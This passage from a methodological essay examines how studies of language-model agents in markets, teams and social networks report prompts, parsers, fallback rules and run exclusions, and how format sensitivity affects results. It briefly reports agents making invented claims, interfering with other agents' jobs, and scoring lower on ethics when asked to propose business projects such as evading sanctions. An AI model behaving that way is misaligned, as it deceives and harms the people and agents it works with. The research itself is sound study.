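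In Chiu and colleagues' job market, an agent that chooses to train gives up the chance to earn money that round. But an agent that bids and wins nothing is still trained in the skill needed for the job it wanted most, so bidding means giving up much less than the basic description of the choice suggests. Chiu and colleagues mention this rule briefly in the main text and explain it in an appendix. A replicator could easily overlook it, just as a reader of Wah and Wellman could overlook their remark about which quote traders use. Agents in the replicated market would then face a much harsher choice between earning and learning.

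### Runs that disappear

A rule-based trader always sends a usable order unless the program has a bug. Language-model agents may return nothing, run out of time or lose contact with the provider's server, and researchers have to decide what to do with those runs. The market articles have no real equivalent of this decision.

Paliskara and colleagues excluded runs of the computing-budget environment in which an agent's requests to the provider failed at least four times in a row. For teams running on Claude Opus 5, this rule removed 101 of 500 runs, including every run of three scenarios. In one of the experiments with leaders, it removed 274 of 500. They list no such exclusions for the single agent that served everyone. Busy teams make more requests, so they may have hit more errors, and the remaining runs could be the quieter ones. That would matter because the study reports low participation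 as one of the main problems of large teams.

Their clinic environment shows how a rule for handling bad replies can affect the results. Each patient has an agent that tries to get an urgent appointment, and the software retires an agent for the rest of the run after five empty replies in a row. This happened in 118 of 120 runs with GPT-5.6-terra when agents could not message one another. As a result, 75 calls went unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time. Some of them might have with a different limit or a restart. Readers know this only because the authors reported both the rule and its consequences, which almost none of the 28 papers in the review did.

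Excluding runs can also change what an average means. In the consulting task, Srinivasan and colleagues asked agents to write business proposals, some for ethically doubtful projects such as getting around sanctions. They scored only runs that produced a proposal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and instructions that put business first, as many as 124 of 150 single-agent runs produced no proposal. The paper does not explain why. If some of those agents refused, the average leaves out their safest behaviour.

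The researchers did investigate another large gap in their data. For Claude Opus 4.7, 81 of 150 single-agent runs had no score, mostly because requests to the model that graded the proposals had failed. Teams of agents still had lower ethics scores than the single agent when the researchers compared only the four complete scenarios or used a different model as the grader. The difference ranged from 0.51 to 1.22 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the check and the type of team.

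### Language models behind the scenes

Wah and Wellman calculated surplus with a formula, and their exchange was ordinary code. In the newer studies, language models also do some of the measuring and simulate parts of the agents' environment. In the computing-budget environment, Claude Opus 5 answers messages to users when the script has no reply. Replacing it could change what the agents learn from their users, even if the agents stayed the same. The 28-paper review found that papers documented such supporting models even less well than the agents.

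The three studies differ in how they checked their judges. Srinivasan and colleagues had two Claude models grade 9,793 proposals for ethics. The scores correlated at 0.95, but two models from one company might share blind spots. Chiu and colleagues compared their judge of agents' reasoning with two people and found a correlation of 0.79. Paliskara and colleagues did not check their judges against people. They used the judges to identify invented claims and interference with other agents' jobs, while the software calculated the main outcomes from its records.

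Some of the text that agents receive comes from software the researchers did not write. Two environments in *Worse Together* run on an existing coding program, which adds its own instructions about editing files and reading documentation. To report the full text for one of these environments, Paliskara and colleagues restarted the program with the same settings and recorded what it supplied. A replicator who copied only the researchers' instructions would give the agents a different prompt.

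AI agents also act on what they are told about the rules, which can differ from the actual rules. Chiu and colleagues tell their agents that the game has a 1 percent chance of ending each round, to discourage short-sighted play, but every game lasts 100 rounds. A zero-intelligence trader never reads a description of its market, so an article on such a market needs to report only the actual rules. A replicator who told Chiu and colleagues' agents the actual length of the game would remove a deliberate safeguard against short-sighted play.

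## What would a description of a language-model agent have to record?

Under ODD's "Submodels" heading, a single pricing rule is enough to describe a zero-intelligence trader. A language-model trader's price comes out of several steps instead:

1. The program collects what the trader may know, such as its limit and the current bid and ask.
2. It turns those values into text and adds fixed instructions.
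3. It sends the text to the model, which generates a reply partly at random.
4. It searches the reply for a price.
5. It checks the price, then places the order, asks again or does something else.

Only the third step lacks a rule that researchers could publish. The other four are ordinary code, so a description can specify them as exactly as a random draw, but ODD has no place for them. Downes and colleagues cite YuLan-OneSim, a system that generates language-model simulations from ODD descriptions in 50 social-science scenarios. Its descriptions cover the types of agents and how they interact, but not which model runs, how the program assembles the prompt or how it reads the reply. Code templates and settings supply those details later.

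### Five additional blocks

ODD+LLM, the extension that Downes and colleagues propose, keeps all seven ODD elements and inserts a new section after the design concepts. The section has five blocks:

- *A. Architecture* (nine entries). Authors state what information the agent has for each decision, what it stores for later, how the program retrieves it, which actions and tools are available, and who can see the agent's messages.
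- *B. Identity* (six entries). This covers the source and exact wording of each agent's persona, how personas differ, and whether they change during a run. The auction's traders have no persona beyond "buyer" or "seller".
- *C. Inference settings* (two entries for the simulation and six for each model). The entries for a model include its exact version, the provider, the dates of access, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. A model that only grades or summarises gets its own record.
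- *D. Behaviour* (two entries for the simulation and 15 for each call site). Authors explain who acts when and how the output of one step enters the next, then document each request to a model.
- *E. Validation* (ten entries). These include the reference for judging the agents' behaviour, the number of runs, the unit over which authors report variation, and whether they tried other forms of the prompt.

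Describing an auction with one model and one call site takes 50 entries, while describing a simulation with three models and nine call sites takes 182. Downes and colleagues reduce this number by requiring a full record only for the main call site and a short inventory of the others, but the inventory can omit details needed for replication. If a second request summarises past orders before each decision, the summary becomes part of the trader's prompt, and nobody can rebuild that prompt without knowing how the program produced the summary.

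### Two traders side by side

The 15 entries for a call site are easiest to understand next to a trader that needs almost none of them. The table below takes the small double auction described earlier under ODD's headings and replaces only the submodel "quote". The language-model trader's prompt follows the one Struski and colleagues printed. The trader's reply format and the handling of bad replies mostly follow *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), which put language models in five kinds of market. The remaining details are illustrative. JSON is a plain-text format with labelled fields, and tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

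| Entry | Zero-intelligence trader | Language-model trader |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for choosing a price | Buyer: any whole cent from $0.01 to *v*. Seller: any whole cent from *c* to $4.00. All equally likely | None; see block C for the model and its settings |
| 1. Inputs | Role and limit | Role, limit, bid, ask, past orders in the market, own past orders |
| 2. Output | A price | JSON with an action (order or pass), a price and a reason |
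| 3. Fixed text | – | All instructions, word for word |
| 4. Turning values into text | – | Prices as "$1.90"; a missing bid as "none"; one sentence per past order, from a printed template |
| 5. Order of the parts | – | Market rules in the system prompt; then past orders, bid and ask, limit and question in the user prompt |
| 6. History | – | Last 50 orders in the market and all of the trader's own |
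| 7. Truncation | – | Older market orders disappear, with no summary |
| 8. Token budget | – | 6,000 tokens of input; if the text is too long, the oldest market orders go first |
| 9. Presentation of the options | – | A question asking whether the trader wants to post an order and, if so, at what price |
| 10. Parser | – | Read the whole reply as JSON; take the action and price fields; ignore the reason |
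| 11. Validity | Always valid | Lower a bid above *v* to *v*; raise an ask below *c* to *c*; treat a missing or negative price as a failure |
| 12. Retries | – | Up to two more requests with the same text |
| 13. Action after the last failure | – | Pass; the turn still counts, and other traders see nothing |
| 14. Failure rate | Zero | Share of turns that needed a retry and share that ended in a pass, for each run |
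| 15. Outside software | – | Name and version of any library that builds prompts or reads replies |

Published studies show how easily two programmers could fill in the right-hand column differently, even though most of it is tedious detail that an author might reasonably expect a competent programmer to supply.

Struski and colleagues define the market history as every posted, rejected and accepted order in the experiment so far. Near the end of five rounds of 300 turns, that could be almost 1,500 lines. However, the sentence templates they print for this history cover only accepted orders and new best prices. The only template for rejections is in the trader's own history. A replicator therefore has to guess whether traders see their rivals' rejected orders, which would reveal something about how eager those rivals are.

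Parsers can be just as strict. In the naming game that Downes and colleagues programmed, the model writes "CHOICE:" followed by a name, such as M. Their code takes everything up to the next space, removes quotation marks and compares the result with the permitted names. It accepts "CHOICE: M" but not "CHOICE: M.", because it doesn't remove the full stop. The program then prompts the model again, unless the name also appears alone on another line. An article could accurately describe this parser as taking the name after "CHOICE", but most programmers who followed that description would write a parser that accepted both answers.

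The validity check matters more economically. Gode and Sunder also tested random traders who were free to deal at a loss, and, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts, those markets did not come close to human efficiency. So the ban on losses accounts for much of the efficiency in their famous result. With language models, the ban can be in the prompt, the program or both. Chupilkin instructs traders to respect their limits, and his program changes any price that breaks them. Struski and colleagues give a similar instruction, but their exchange accepts loss-making orders. A buyer with a value of $2.50 who mistakenly bids $3.00 may lose money in their market. Chupilkin's program would change the bid to $2.50, still the highest the buyer could make without risking a loss.

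### When a reply contains no usable price

Suppose the bid is $1.80 and the ask is $2.10. A buyer with a value of $2.50, whose last bid was $1.75, replies in ordinary prose that $1.90 seems fair but that it would go up to $2.10. The retries fail in the same way. What happens next depends entirely on the fallback rule:

| Fallback rule | Order | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | None | None, but the turn is over |
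| Repeat the trader's last order | $1.75 | None, because the bid is already higher |
| Use the first price in the reply | $1.90 | The bid rises to $1.90 |
| Use the last price in the reply | $2.10 | The buyer trades at $2.10 |
| Draw a random price within the limit | $0.01 to $2.50 | A trade 16% of the time, a higher bid 12%, nothing 72% |

An article that omits this rule could describe any of the five markets. Struski and colleagues print their prompts in full, but their article gives no parser, retry or fallback rule, so a replicator would have to look for them in the released code. Leaving these out is like leaving out the highest price that a zero-intelligence seller may ask.

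A missing price limit affects every order a random seller posts, but a missing fallback rule affects only failed replies. Even a modest failure rate could still have a visible effect. If 5 percent of replies fail in a round of 300 turns, the program has to supply 15 decisions. If it supplies random orders, about 9 percent of them would trade immediately, given the bid and ask above and all 22 traders still in the market. That would add between one and two trades per round. Struski and colleagues' GPT-5.4 markets averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round. If the fallback were a pass, the failures would add no trades.

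In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), agents repeatedly revise an estimate after seeing their neighbours' estimates. In one set of experiments, the fallback rate, meaning the share of decisions made by the program instead of the model, averaged at most 3.18 percent in any condition but was 37.87 percent in one run. An average can hide a run like this, so authors should report the rate for each run.

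Researchers have chosen very different fallbacks. The program in *Local Agreement* repeats the agent's previous estimate, which its neighbours then treat as a current opinion. This makes a failing agent look stubborn. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the program tries up to ten times and then picks the option "GREEN", although the paper reports that no such failures occurred with its main model. Downes and colleagues' program picks a name at random. Retries can distort behaviour too. If hesitant replies are more likely to break the format, asking again until one fits will make the agents seem more decisive than the model is.

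*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) shows how to check whether a fallback could have produced a finding. In its simulated negotiations, the fallback is to record an unreadable turn as opposition, which can only make agreement less likely. The researchers recoded every failed turn as a concession and accepted a lack of agreement as real behaviour only if agreements remained rare. Fallbacks made up at most 5.3 percent of turns in any condition, yet three conditions failed the test. The check uses the saved logs and needs no new runs, but it cannot show how the other negotiators would have answered a real concession. In an auction, where each order changes what later traders see, researchers would have to run the market again with a different fallback.

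Chupilkin's results show why readers need to know how often replies fail as well as how the program handles failures. His program treats an unreadable reply as a pass. Each trader in his double auction gets only one turn per period, so a trader whose reply fails loses its chance to trade in that period. Markets of Gemini traders realised 35.2 percent of the available surplus in the double auction, but all of it in a call market, where every trader submits a sealed price and the program matches them. Chupilkin does not report how often replies failed, so readers cannot tell how many of Gemini's passes were deliberate. Possibly all of them were, since Gemini clearly handled the similar reply format in the call market. Readers should be able to check this in the raw replies, which he plans to release.

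### What carries over from ODD

Replacing the trader with a language-model agent leaves most of the auction's description unchanged, including the purpose, the entities, the order of turns, the starting limits and the absence of outside data. Under "Submodels", "match" also stays the same, and only "quote" has to be replaced with a call-site record.

These ordinary elements matter as much as before. Chupilkin kept the models, values, costs and payoff instructions constant and changed only the rules of exchange. The share of surplus that traders realised ranged from 56.4 percent, when the program paired buyers and sellers at random to bargain, to 88.6 percent in call markets. A replicator with a perfect call-site record but a vague account of the exchange would have to guess at rules that can greatly change the result.

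The headings stay the same, but some of what authors write under them changes. For example, the history of past orders is not a state variable in the zero-intelligence auction, because no trader uses it, but it becomes one when it is part of a prompt. Under design concepts, the original traders have no objectives, while the language-model traders have instructions to maximise profit and can adapt to earlier prices.

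ODD+LLM also has authors describe the order of events twice, under ODD's scheduling heading and in block D, so the two accounts can disagree. The prompt may contain a third. Struski and colleagues describe a round as ending after 300 turns. The prompt given to the traders says that a round also ends once nobody can improve on the current prices, and it doesn't mention the number 300. A replicator needs both versions because the program follows the published description, while the traders plan according to the prompt.

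### Can a configuration file replace prose?

A configuration file is a text file of named settings that a program reads when it starts. Downes and colleagues argue that such a file can serve as the whole of block D, without a separate prose description, if it includes every entry. Because the program takes its settings from the file, the file shows the settings the program received.

Their own example shows the limits of this idea. It includes these three settings:

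```
memory_format: "table"
person_framing: "third_person_observer"
parse_failure: "resample_max_3"
```

Anyone who has the program can rerun the simulation with this file, but the settings are labels for choices made elsewhere in the code. A reader without the program cannot work out the wording of the prompt from "third_person_observer", or learn from "resample_max_3" that the program picks a name at random after the last failure. Downes and colleagues supply this information separately by printing the prompt, the columns of the table and the parser. A file that included all of that text would be a full description.

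A complete configuration file would still not explain why a setting has its value. Chiu and colleagues deliberately misinform their agents about when the game will end. Someone replicating the study might take the mismatch between the stated and actual end in the file for a mistake and correct it, unless a written description explained that it was deliberate.

A settings file also doesn't record what the code does with each setting. Isaac and Ramaswamy suspected that Chiarella and Iori's program converted the time horizon twice. A settings file would not have exposed this, because it would have recorded only the horizon itself.

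Configuration files can also let researchers change one part of a simulation while keeping the rest fixed. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulation into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation for this purpose. Its software, SiliSocS, saves the final settings, seeds, event logs and agents' actions from every run. A separate study file states the research question, hypotheses and predictions, and links each to the folders holding the relevant runs.

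ODD+LLM is mainly for rebuilding an agent, whereas EASE lets readers trace a published claim back to the runs behind it. Sarangi and colleagues print a sample study file that compares how varied agents' posts are under two OpenAI models. The file lists one run per model in each of two scenarios, so readers can see that the comparison rests on four runs. It identifies one model only as "gpt4omini", so readers who want the exact version would have to look in the saved settings, which may not record it.

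They tested EASE by rebuilding a published simulation of echo chambers, in which agents on a social network influence one another's beliefs. On a network with a few very well-connected members, polarisation rose by 0.590, compared with 0.584 in the original article. On a random network it rose by 0.460, about half the published 0.936. On a third type of network, disagreement between neighbours rose slightly, although the original article reported a fall. These differences may not come from the rebuild, because the original code gave results that differed from the article's too. The test shows that EASE can express an existing simulation, but because the team had the original code, it does not show that an outsider could rebuild one from EASE files alone.

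Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that "explicit configuration does not guarantee a valid configuration". In one of their own studies, they tested whether agents on a simulated social network are more active when an algorithm selects the posts they see. With a limit of 12 actions per turn, the algorithm made no clear difference, because agents nearly always reached the limit. With a limit of 20, agents averaged 16.91 actions with one recommendation algorithm and 15.60 with posts in chronological order. The configuration file for the first experiment would have recorded the limit of 12, but somebody still had to notice that the limit was too low for the effect to appear.

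Multi-Agent Social Simulation (MASS), a 2026 protocol, standardises what researchers archive. A prompt manifest contains the prompts and notes on what each agent may see. A replication manifest lists model names, run dates, settings, data versions, retry rules and any identifier for the provider's software. A full log includes failed replies and the reasons they failed, but only usable replies enter the analysis. The manifests would help someone rerun or audit a study, but they are less useful for rebuilding one because neither has an entry for the parser.

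### Evidence for the extension

Nobody has yet shown that ODD+LLM helps people rebuild simulations. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a study in which readers reconstruct requests to a model from completed records. Their review of 28 papers establishes that information is missing, but not that this form is the best way to collect it or that authors who use it will notice their own omissions. An author could complete the parser entry without thinking to mention full stops, and ODD's own checklists have the same limitation.

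A useful test of the record could be run without the language model, because everything at a call site except the model's reply is ordinary code. A replicator can therefore hold that code to the strictest standard, numerical identity. The original authors would save some states of the market, the exact prompts their program produced from them, and a sample of replies with the resulting orders. A rebuilt program should produce the same prompts, character for character, and turn the same replies into the same orders. If it failed, the replicator would know which entry in the record to check. Researchers could give one group of programmers an ordinary article and another group the article with an ODD+LLM record, then count how many in each group wrote a program that passed.

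The amount of work a standard form would require is also unknown. Downes and colleagues needed one configuration file and a results section for their own simulation, which has one call site. That is little evidence about a simulation with nine call sites, for which researchers might fill in 182 entries carelessly. Researchers with complex simulations would benefit most from a standard form but also have the most reason to avoid it.

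A complete record also can't reveal what a provider changes without notice. Downes and colleagues recorded a dated model name and the dates of access, but still could not identify the exact build they had used. *Local Agreement* replaced four failed runs with new ones under the same model name, and could not verify that the same version had produced both sets. In such cases, researchers can only record that the build is unknown, which at least alerts a replicator to one possible cause of a mismatch.

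It is also unclear which entries are worth the effort of recording. Downes and colleagues' experiment varied choices that correspond to only six items in the protocol. They justify the other items mainly by how often published studies omit them, but even a detail that every study in a field omits may have no effect on the results.

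## Do small choices matter as much with AI agents as with rule-based traders?

The interpretation of one ambiguous trading rule reversed several of Wah and Wellman's conclusions, while most of the replicators' other guesses seem to have done no harm. Researchers who deliberately vary the set-up of AI-agent simulations have also found that most small changes have no detectable effect and a few change the result completely. With AI agents, however, some of the decisive changes alter only the text that agents read, not the rules of the simulation.

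### One persona in three formats

The best-known example uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Ye and colleagues' version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Two copies of one language model played ten rounds, and the team ran each condition 30 times.

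Every player was given the persona of a strategic participant who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The team wrote this persona as two sentences of prose, as four bullet points, and as a small table with labels such as "Goal" and "Style". In May 2026 they reported that GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with bullets than with prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

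The team published fuller results in October in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The next table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of a model play each other. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| Change | GPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
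| Persona: prose to table | −1.2* | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Game rules: standard to moral wording | +19.3 | +0.8* | −9.0* | +2.2 |
| Game rules: standard wording to wording about risk | +4.7* | +3.3 | −7.5* | −6.7 |
| History of play: largest gap among four formats | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 percent of rounds with prose, 23 percent with bullets and 97 percent with the table. DeepSeek seemed almost unaffected in May because the 1-point figure compared only prose and bullets, and the table had a larger effect. Presenting the history as a table or as a narrative with or without summary statistics made little difference to three of the models. Gemini's 13.8-point difference would be a large effect, but 30 runs were too few to confirm it.

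The three personas differ slightly in content. Staying competitive is a subordinate clause in the prose version, but it has its own line in the bulleted version. That line can't explain GPT-5.2's collapse, though, because the table also contains it.

Unreadable replies are another possible explanation, since the program records "defect" if it cannot read a reply after one retry. The *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on question-answering tasks and found that differences in accuracy between prompt formats depended strongly on whether its program could read the answers. Ye and colleagues do not report failure rates for each persona, but every persona came with the same reply format, so failures are unlikely to account for 75 points. Checking the team's saved logs could confirm whether they do.

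The October results also show a difference that the team did not set out to test. In the persona experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 percent of the time when given the prose persona. It had the same persona in the experiment on game rules, but there it cooperated at most 81 percent of the time under the standard wording, because the moral wording raised cooperation by 19 points. The difference is probably due to the slightly different words the two experiments use to describe the same payoffs.

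### Why a small difference can grow

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs that always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, or copy the other player's last move. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs and by 75 against another copy of itself. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, but for DeepSeek it was 10 points against the programs and 1 against a copy.

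Players who respond to each other can magnify a difference. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Players with one persona format defect unprovoked 1 percent of the time, and players with another do so 20 percent of the time. Against a program that always cooperates, they cooperate in 99 and 80 percent of rounds, a gap of 19 points. When two players with the same format meet for ten rounds, one unprovoked defection ends cooperation for good, so the rates fall to 91 and 25 percent, a gap of 66 points.

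The experiment does not isolate this mechanism, because the prompts also differed. A model facing a program is told that its opponent follows a fixed, unknown policy. A model facing its copy is told that the opponent is another model with the same prompt framing, which gives it a reason to expect similar choices. The table persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points on average against the programs but by only 1 point against a copy. That difference is hard to explain by feedback alone, which suggests that the information about the opponent matters.

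### How common is this sensitivity?

The 75-point gap is an extreme case. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 freely downloadable models in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Presenting the same information differently, such as in a table instead of a sentence, shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content or set-up, such as a self-interested persona or a shorter memory, shifted it in 56 of 111.

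Both counts exclude comparisons in which every run gave the same result, so they understate how common harmless changes are. However, each changed version had only ten runs, enough to detect large shifts but not small ones.

Some of the eight shifts were large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 points. Putting the persona in a table cut the share of runs in which another model's agents agreed on a shared name from 90 percent to zero. Telling a third model to reason step by step, which Bin Tareaf counts as a change of set-up, cut its cooperation by 99 points.

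*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) is more reassuring. It paraphrased 262 prompts about whom or what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, and found no reliable overall shift in four models' choices. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over 262 prompts, and these were single decisions, so no other agent could magnify a difference.

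Bin Tareaf's models are small, and the four that Ye and colleagues tested are no longer the newest. The market and team studies described earlier use GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, but nobody seems to have repeated the persona test on them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than the less capable GPT-3.5, but was still affected by it. GPT-5.2 is much newer than both and its behaviour still changed drastically, so it isn't safe to assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

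### Echo chambers

Ye and colleagues' second simulation has 100 agents on a social network, each with a fixed opinion about regulating AI. In each of 15 rounds, active agents see recent posts from their neighbours and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. The main outcome is assortativity, which is zero if agents respond to like-minded and opposing users as often as expected by chance, and rises towards 1 as they favour their own side.

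In May, the team reported that GPT-5.2 agents formed stronger echo chambers when like-minded agents started with more links to one another. Assortativity rose from 0.14 in the least clustered network to 0.29 in the most clustered. Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised it by 0.03. Increasing how often agents were active had no significant effect.

The October results for the same model reversed the last two findings. More frequent activity now raised assortativity by 0.068, while the longer feed changed it by 0.001, with a 95 percent interval from −0.018 to 0.021. This interval excludes the increase reported in May, so a stricter statistical test cannot fully account for the difference, and the October article does not explain it. The May result may have been due to chance, since the team tested many differences without correcting for multiple comparisons, or the set-up may have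 changed.

The October study also compared profiles written as bullet points with profiles written as prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7 percent of matched decisions, but responded to the same user in only 55 percent. The second figure is hard to interpret because replies are partly random and the measure counts two silent agents as disagreeing. Comparing two batches of runs with identical profiles would have shown how much disagreement to expect by chance, much as Ratliff-Crain and colleagues tested their market model against itself.

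The group outcome is better evidence. Assortativity was 0.19 lower with prose, averaged over 30 pairs of runs. The direction of the change in behaviour also depended on the model, as prose made GPT-5.2 agents respond to opponents more often and DeepSeek V4 Flash agents less often.

Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt an echo-chamber study and found that the choice of model mattered more than the interface. When they replaced direct exchanges of opinion with a Twitter-like platform, neighbours still came to hold similar beliefs, with a correlation of 0.41. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the correlation was −0.11. With Qwen3.5-4B, the rebuilt simulation would fail even relational equivalence, because the direction of the result changed.

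### An instruction that is easy to miss

A replicator needs to know how much a result could change depending on choices the article leaves unclear. A multiverse analysis measures this by running the study under many defensible versions of those choices. Downes and colleagues did this for the 2025 naming game study by Flint Ashery and others. The interpretation of that study's results is also disputed for other reasons.

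The group has 24 agents, who choose between two names, M and Q. When two agents meet, both gain 100 points if they choose the same name and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five interactions. Downes and colleagues ran a baseline version and seven alternatives, each differing from it by one change, all with 20 seeds.

| Version | Runs settling on M | Average round of convergence |
|---|---|---|
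| Baseline | 35% | 16.1 |
| History as a narrative instead of a table | 45% | 15.6 |
| History in JSON format | 30% | 17.6 |
| Oldest interactions first | 45% | 19.9 |
| Score covers the whole game instead of the last five interactions | 35% | 14.9 |
| All agents paired off in every round | 55% | 19.4 |
| Random name after an unreadable reply, with no retry | 35% | 15.3 |
| Model is a player instead of an observer | 100% | 5.3 |

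In the baseline, the model watches two players and predicts which name Player 1 will choose. In the last version, it reads that it is playing and has to choose a name itself. That change made every run settle on M, about three times as fast as in the baseline.

Flint Ashery's article does state that the model acts as an outside observer, but a programmer building a naming game would naturally write "you are playing" and could easily miss the remark. The last version shows the effect of overlooking an instruction the article gives. The only choice that Downes and colleagues considered truly open was how to handle unreadable replies. Changing it had no effect on the share, probably because fewer than 1 percent of replies were unreadable.

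The other six alternatives produced differences no larger than chance could explain, but they may still affect the result. With 20 runs per version, a standard test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if it raised the share from 35 to nearly 80 percent. The experiment also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and different settings from the original study, so it cannot show how the original agents would have reacted.

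Before running the full game, the team asked the model for single choices after various short histories. In the baseline with no history, it chose M 68 percent of the time, yet about two-thirds of the groups settled on Q. After certain mirror-image histories, the model favoured M as an observer and Q as a player, but every group of players settled on M. Testing a prompt on single decisions would therefore have predicted the group's result poorly.

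In Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game, every agent saw the same ten names in the same order, a detail few authors would think to report. When each agent received its own random order, agents using seven of the eight models still settled on a name in every run but took about one and a half to two and a half times as long. With the eighth model, agreement became unreliable. The shared order had been helping agents coordinate. Bin Tareaf changed the fallback for unreadable replies at the same time, from the first name on the list to a random one, which may account for some of the slowdown.

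### Substance, wording and the greedy rule

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist, TRAILS, for deciding what to vary. It separates changes to the simulated system from changes to how the system is presented to the model. The eight groups of system changes cover the agents (such as their model and memory), their interactions (such as who acts when) and the environment (such as the network). The five groups of presentation changes are format, the order and placement of instructions, wording, the presentation of past events, and the order of interactions.

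A companion form, the Social Simulation Audit Card, has five steps. Researchers state their claim, classify the possible changes, decide in advance what to vary and what result would preserve the claim, report the effects, and then limit the claim accordingly. They also judge whether each change corresponds to something meaningful in human life or social theory. Sensitivity to a meaningful change shows where the claim applies, while sensitivity to any other change shows that the claim depends on the implementation.

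GPT-5.2's cooperation counts as "implementation-sensitive" because it changes when the persona is written in bullet points, a formatting choice that has no equivalent in people. The moral wording of the game is different because people might also react to it, so researchers should state the wording when they report the result.

The boundary between substance and wording is not always clear. Ye and colleagues treat moral language as a change in presentation, while Bin Tareaf treats it as a change in content because it adds a judgement. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates from previously published rates that describing a dilemma as sharing between friends, rather than as business, raises cooperation by about 31 points. The payoffs stay the same, but the agents learn something about their relationship. Counting such cases as changes in wording would make language models look much more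 erratic than Bin Tareaf's figure of 8 in 71 suggests.

The greedy rule in Wah and Wellman's market was a substantive choice. Its ambiguous wording affected only people who read the article, because the simulated traders did not take text as input. Two programs that implement the same trading rule in different code should produce the same trades, apart from small differences in arithmetic.

The audit card would treat the two halves of the rule differently. Real traders may watch either their own exchange or the whole market, so if the result depends on that choice, a claim about fragmentation applies only where traders watch the prices the model assumes. Raising an order to the trader's full valuation because of one exchange's price, and then sending it to another exchange, looks more like a programming accident. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues changed both halves at once, so it is unclear whether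 the original conclusion about fragmentation is limited in scope or depends on an accident.

Researchers still need judgement when they use the card. In May, Ye and colleagues concluded that echo chambers appeared only in some networks, using a threshold of half of all interactions staying within a group. In October they called the evidence for echo chambers inconclusive because they had not specified what would count as one. Their own form tells researchers to decide this before seeing the results.

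### "All simulations are sensitive"

Ye and colleagues accept the objection that language models are not unusual in being sensitive to small choices. Rule-based models depend on their starting conditions and parameters, and experiments on people depend on samples and measurements. Ye and colleagues argue that other fields have developed procedures for dealing with this sensitivity, so research on AI agents needs them too.

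Small choices had already proved important in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several programs together by trial and error. Several new methods appeared to beat an established one, QMIX, at coordinating units in the video game StarCraft. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) found that coding details strongly affected these gains. With comparable settings, QMIX did better than the newer methods. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) then reviewed 75 papers and proposed common rules for running and reporting comparisons.

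The critic is right that the evidence does not show AI-agent studies to be more fragile overall. Switching the greedy rule cut traders' surplus by more than half, an effect comparable to the largest ones here. Nobody has run the same market with random traders and then with language models, and counted how many of the same small changes alter the result in each case.

Language models make the problem harder to manage. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues could follow a single order through their market and see why the arbitrageur gained, but nobody can trace why GPT-5.2 responded to bullet points as it did. A robustness check on a rule-based program also remains valid as long as the program stays the same, whereas a check on one language model is weak evidence about the next. The persona format that greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, for example, barely affected DeepSeek's.

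Checking the effects of small choices also takes many model calls. Downes and colleagues needed about 32,000 to test eight versions of a very simple game, and would have needed about 256,000 to test all 64 combinations of six two-way choices. Changing one choice at a time takes fewer calls but misses the effects of combinations. These clearly matter, since GPT-5.2's reaction to the table persona depended almost entirely on its opponent. Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the choices most likely to affect the claim and stating which others remain untested.

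### Artefact or finding?

If the agents stand in for people, their sensitivity to whether a persona is written in bullet points or prose is an artefact, because nothing in human cooperation corresponds to the format of a persona. Comparing the results with human data does not solve the problem. Bin Tareaf cites a range of 20 to 50 percent for average cooperation in studies of people. GPT-5.2 falls within it when the persona is in bullets and far above it when the persona is in prose. A researcher who kept the bullets because they gave a result in the human range would have tuned the simulation to match, and would have little reason to trust it when the game changed.

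If the study is about GPT-5.2 itself, the same 75-point difference is a finding. When a company uses the model to negotiate, a manager who reformats its instructions as a list could turn a cooperative negotiator into a hostile one. Likewise, a competitor might exploit a model that changes its choice when two options swap places. Averaging over formats would hide an effect that the company needs to know about.

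Even in a study of the AI system itself, a result's sensitivity to a small choice is not always a finding about that system. The rule that records an unreadable reply as "defect" belongs to the experimenter's program, and a real negotiating system might ask again or alert a person. Sarangi and colleagues' limit on actions, which hid the effect of a recommendation algorithm, is a similar case. Such choices matter to a claim about deployed agents only if the deployed system shares them.

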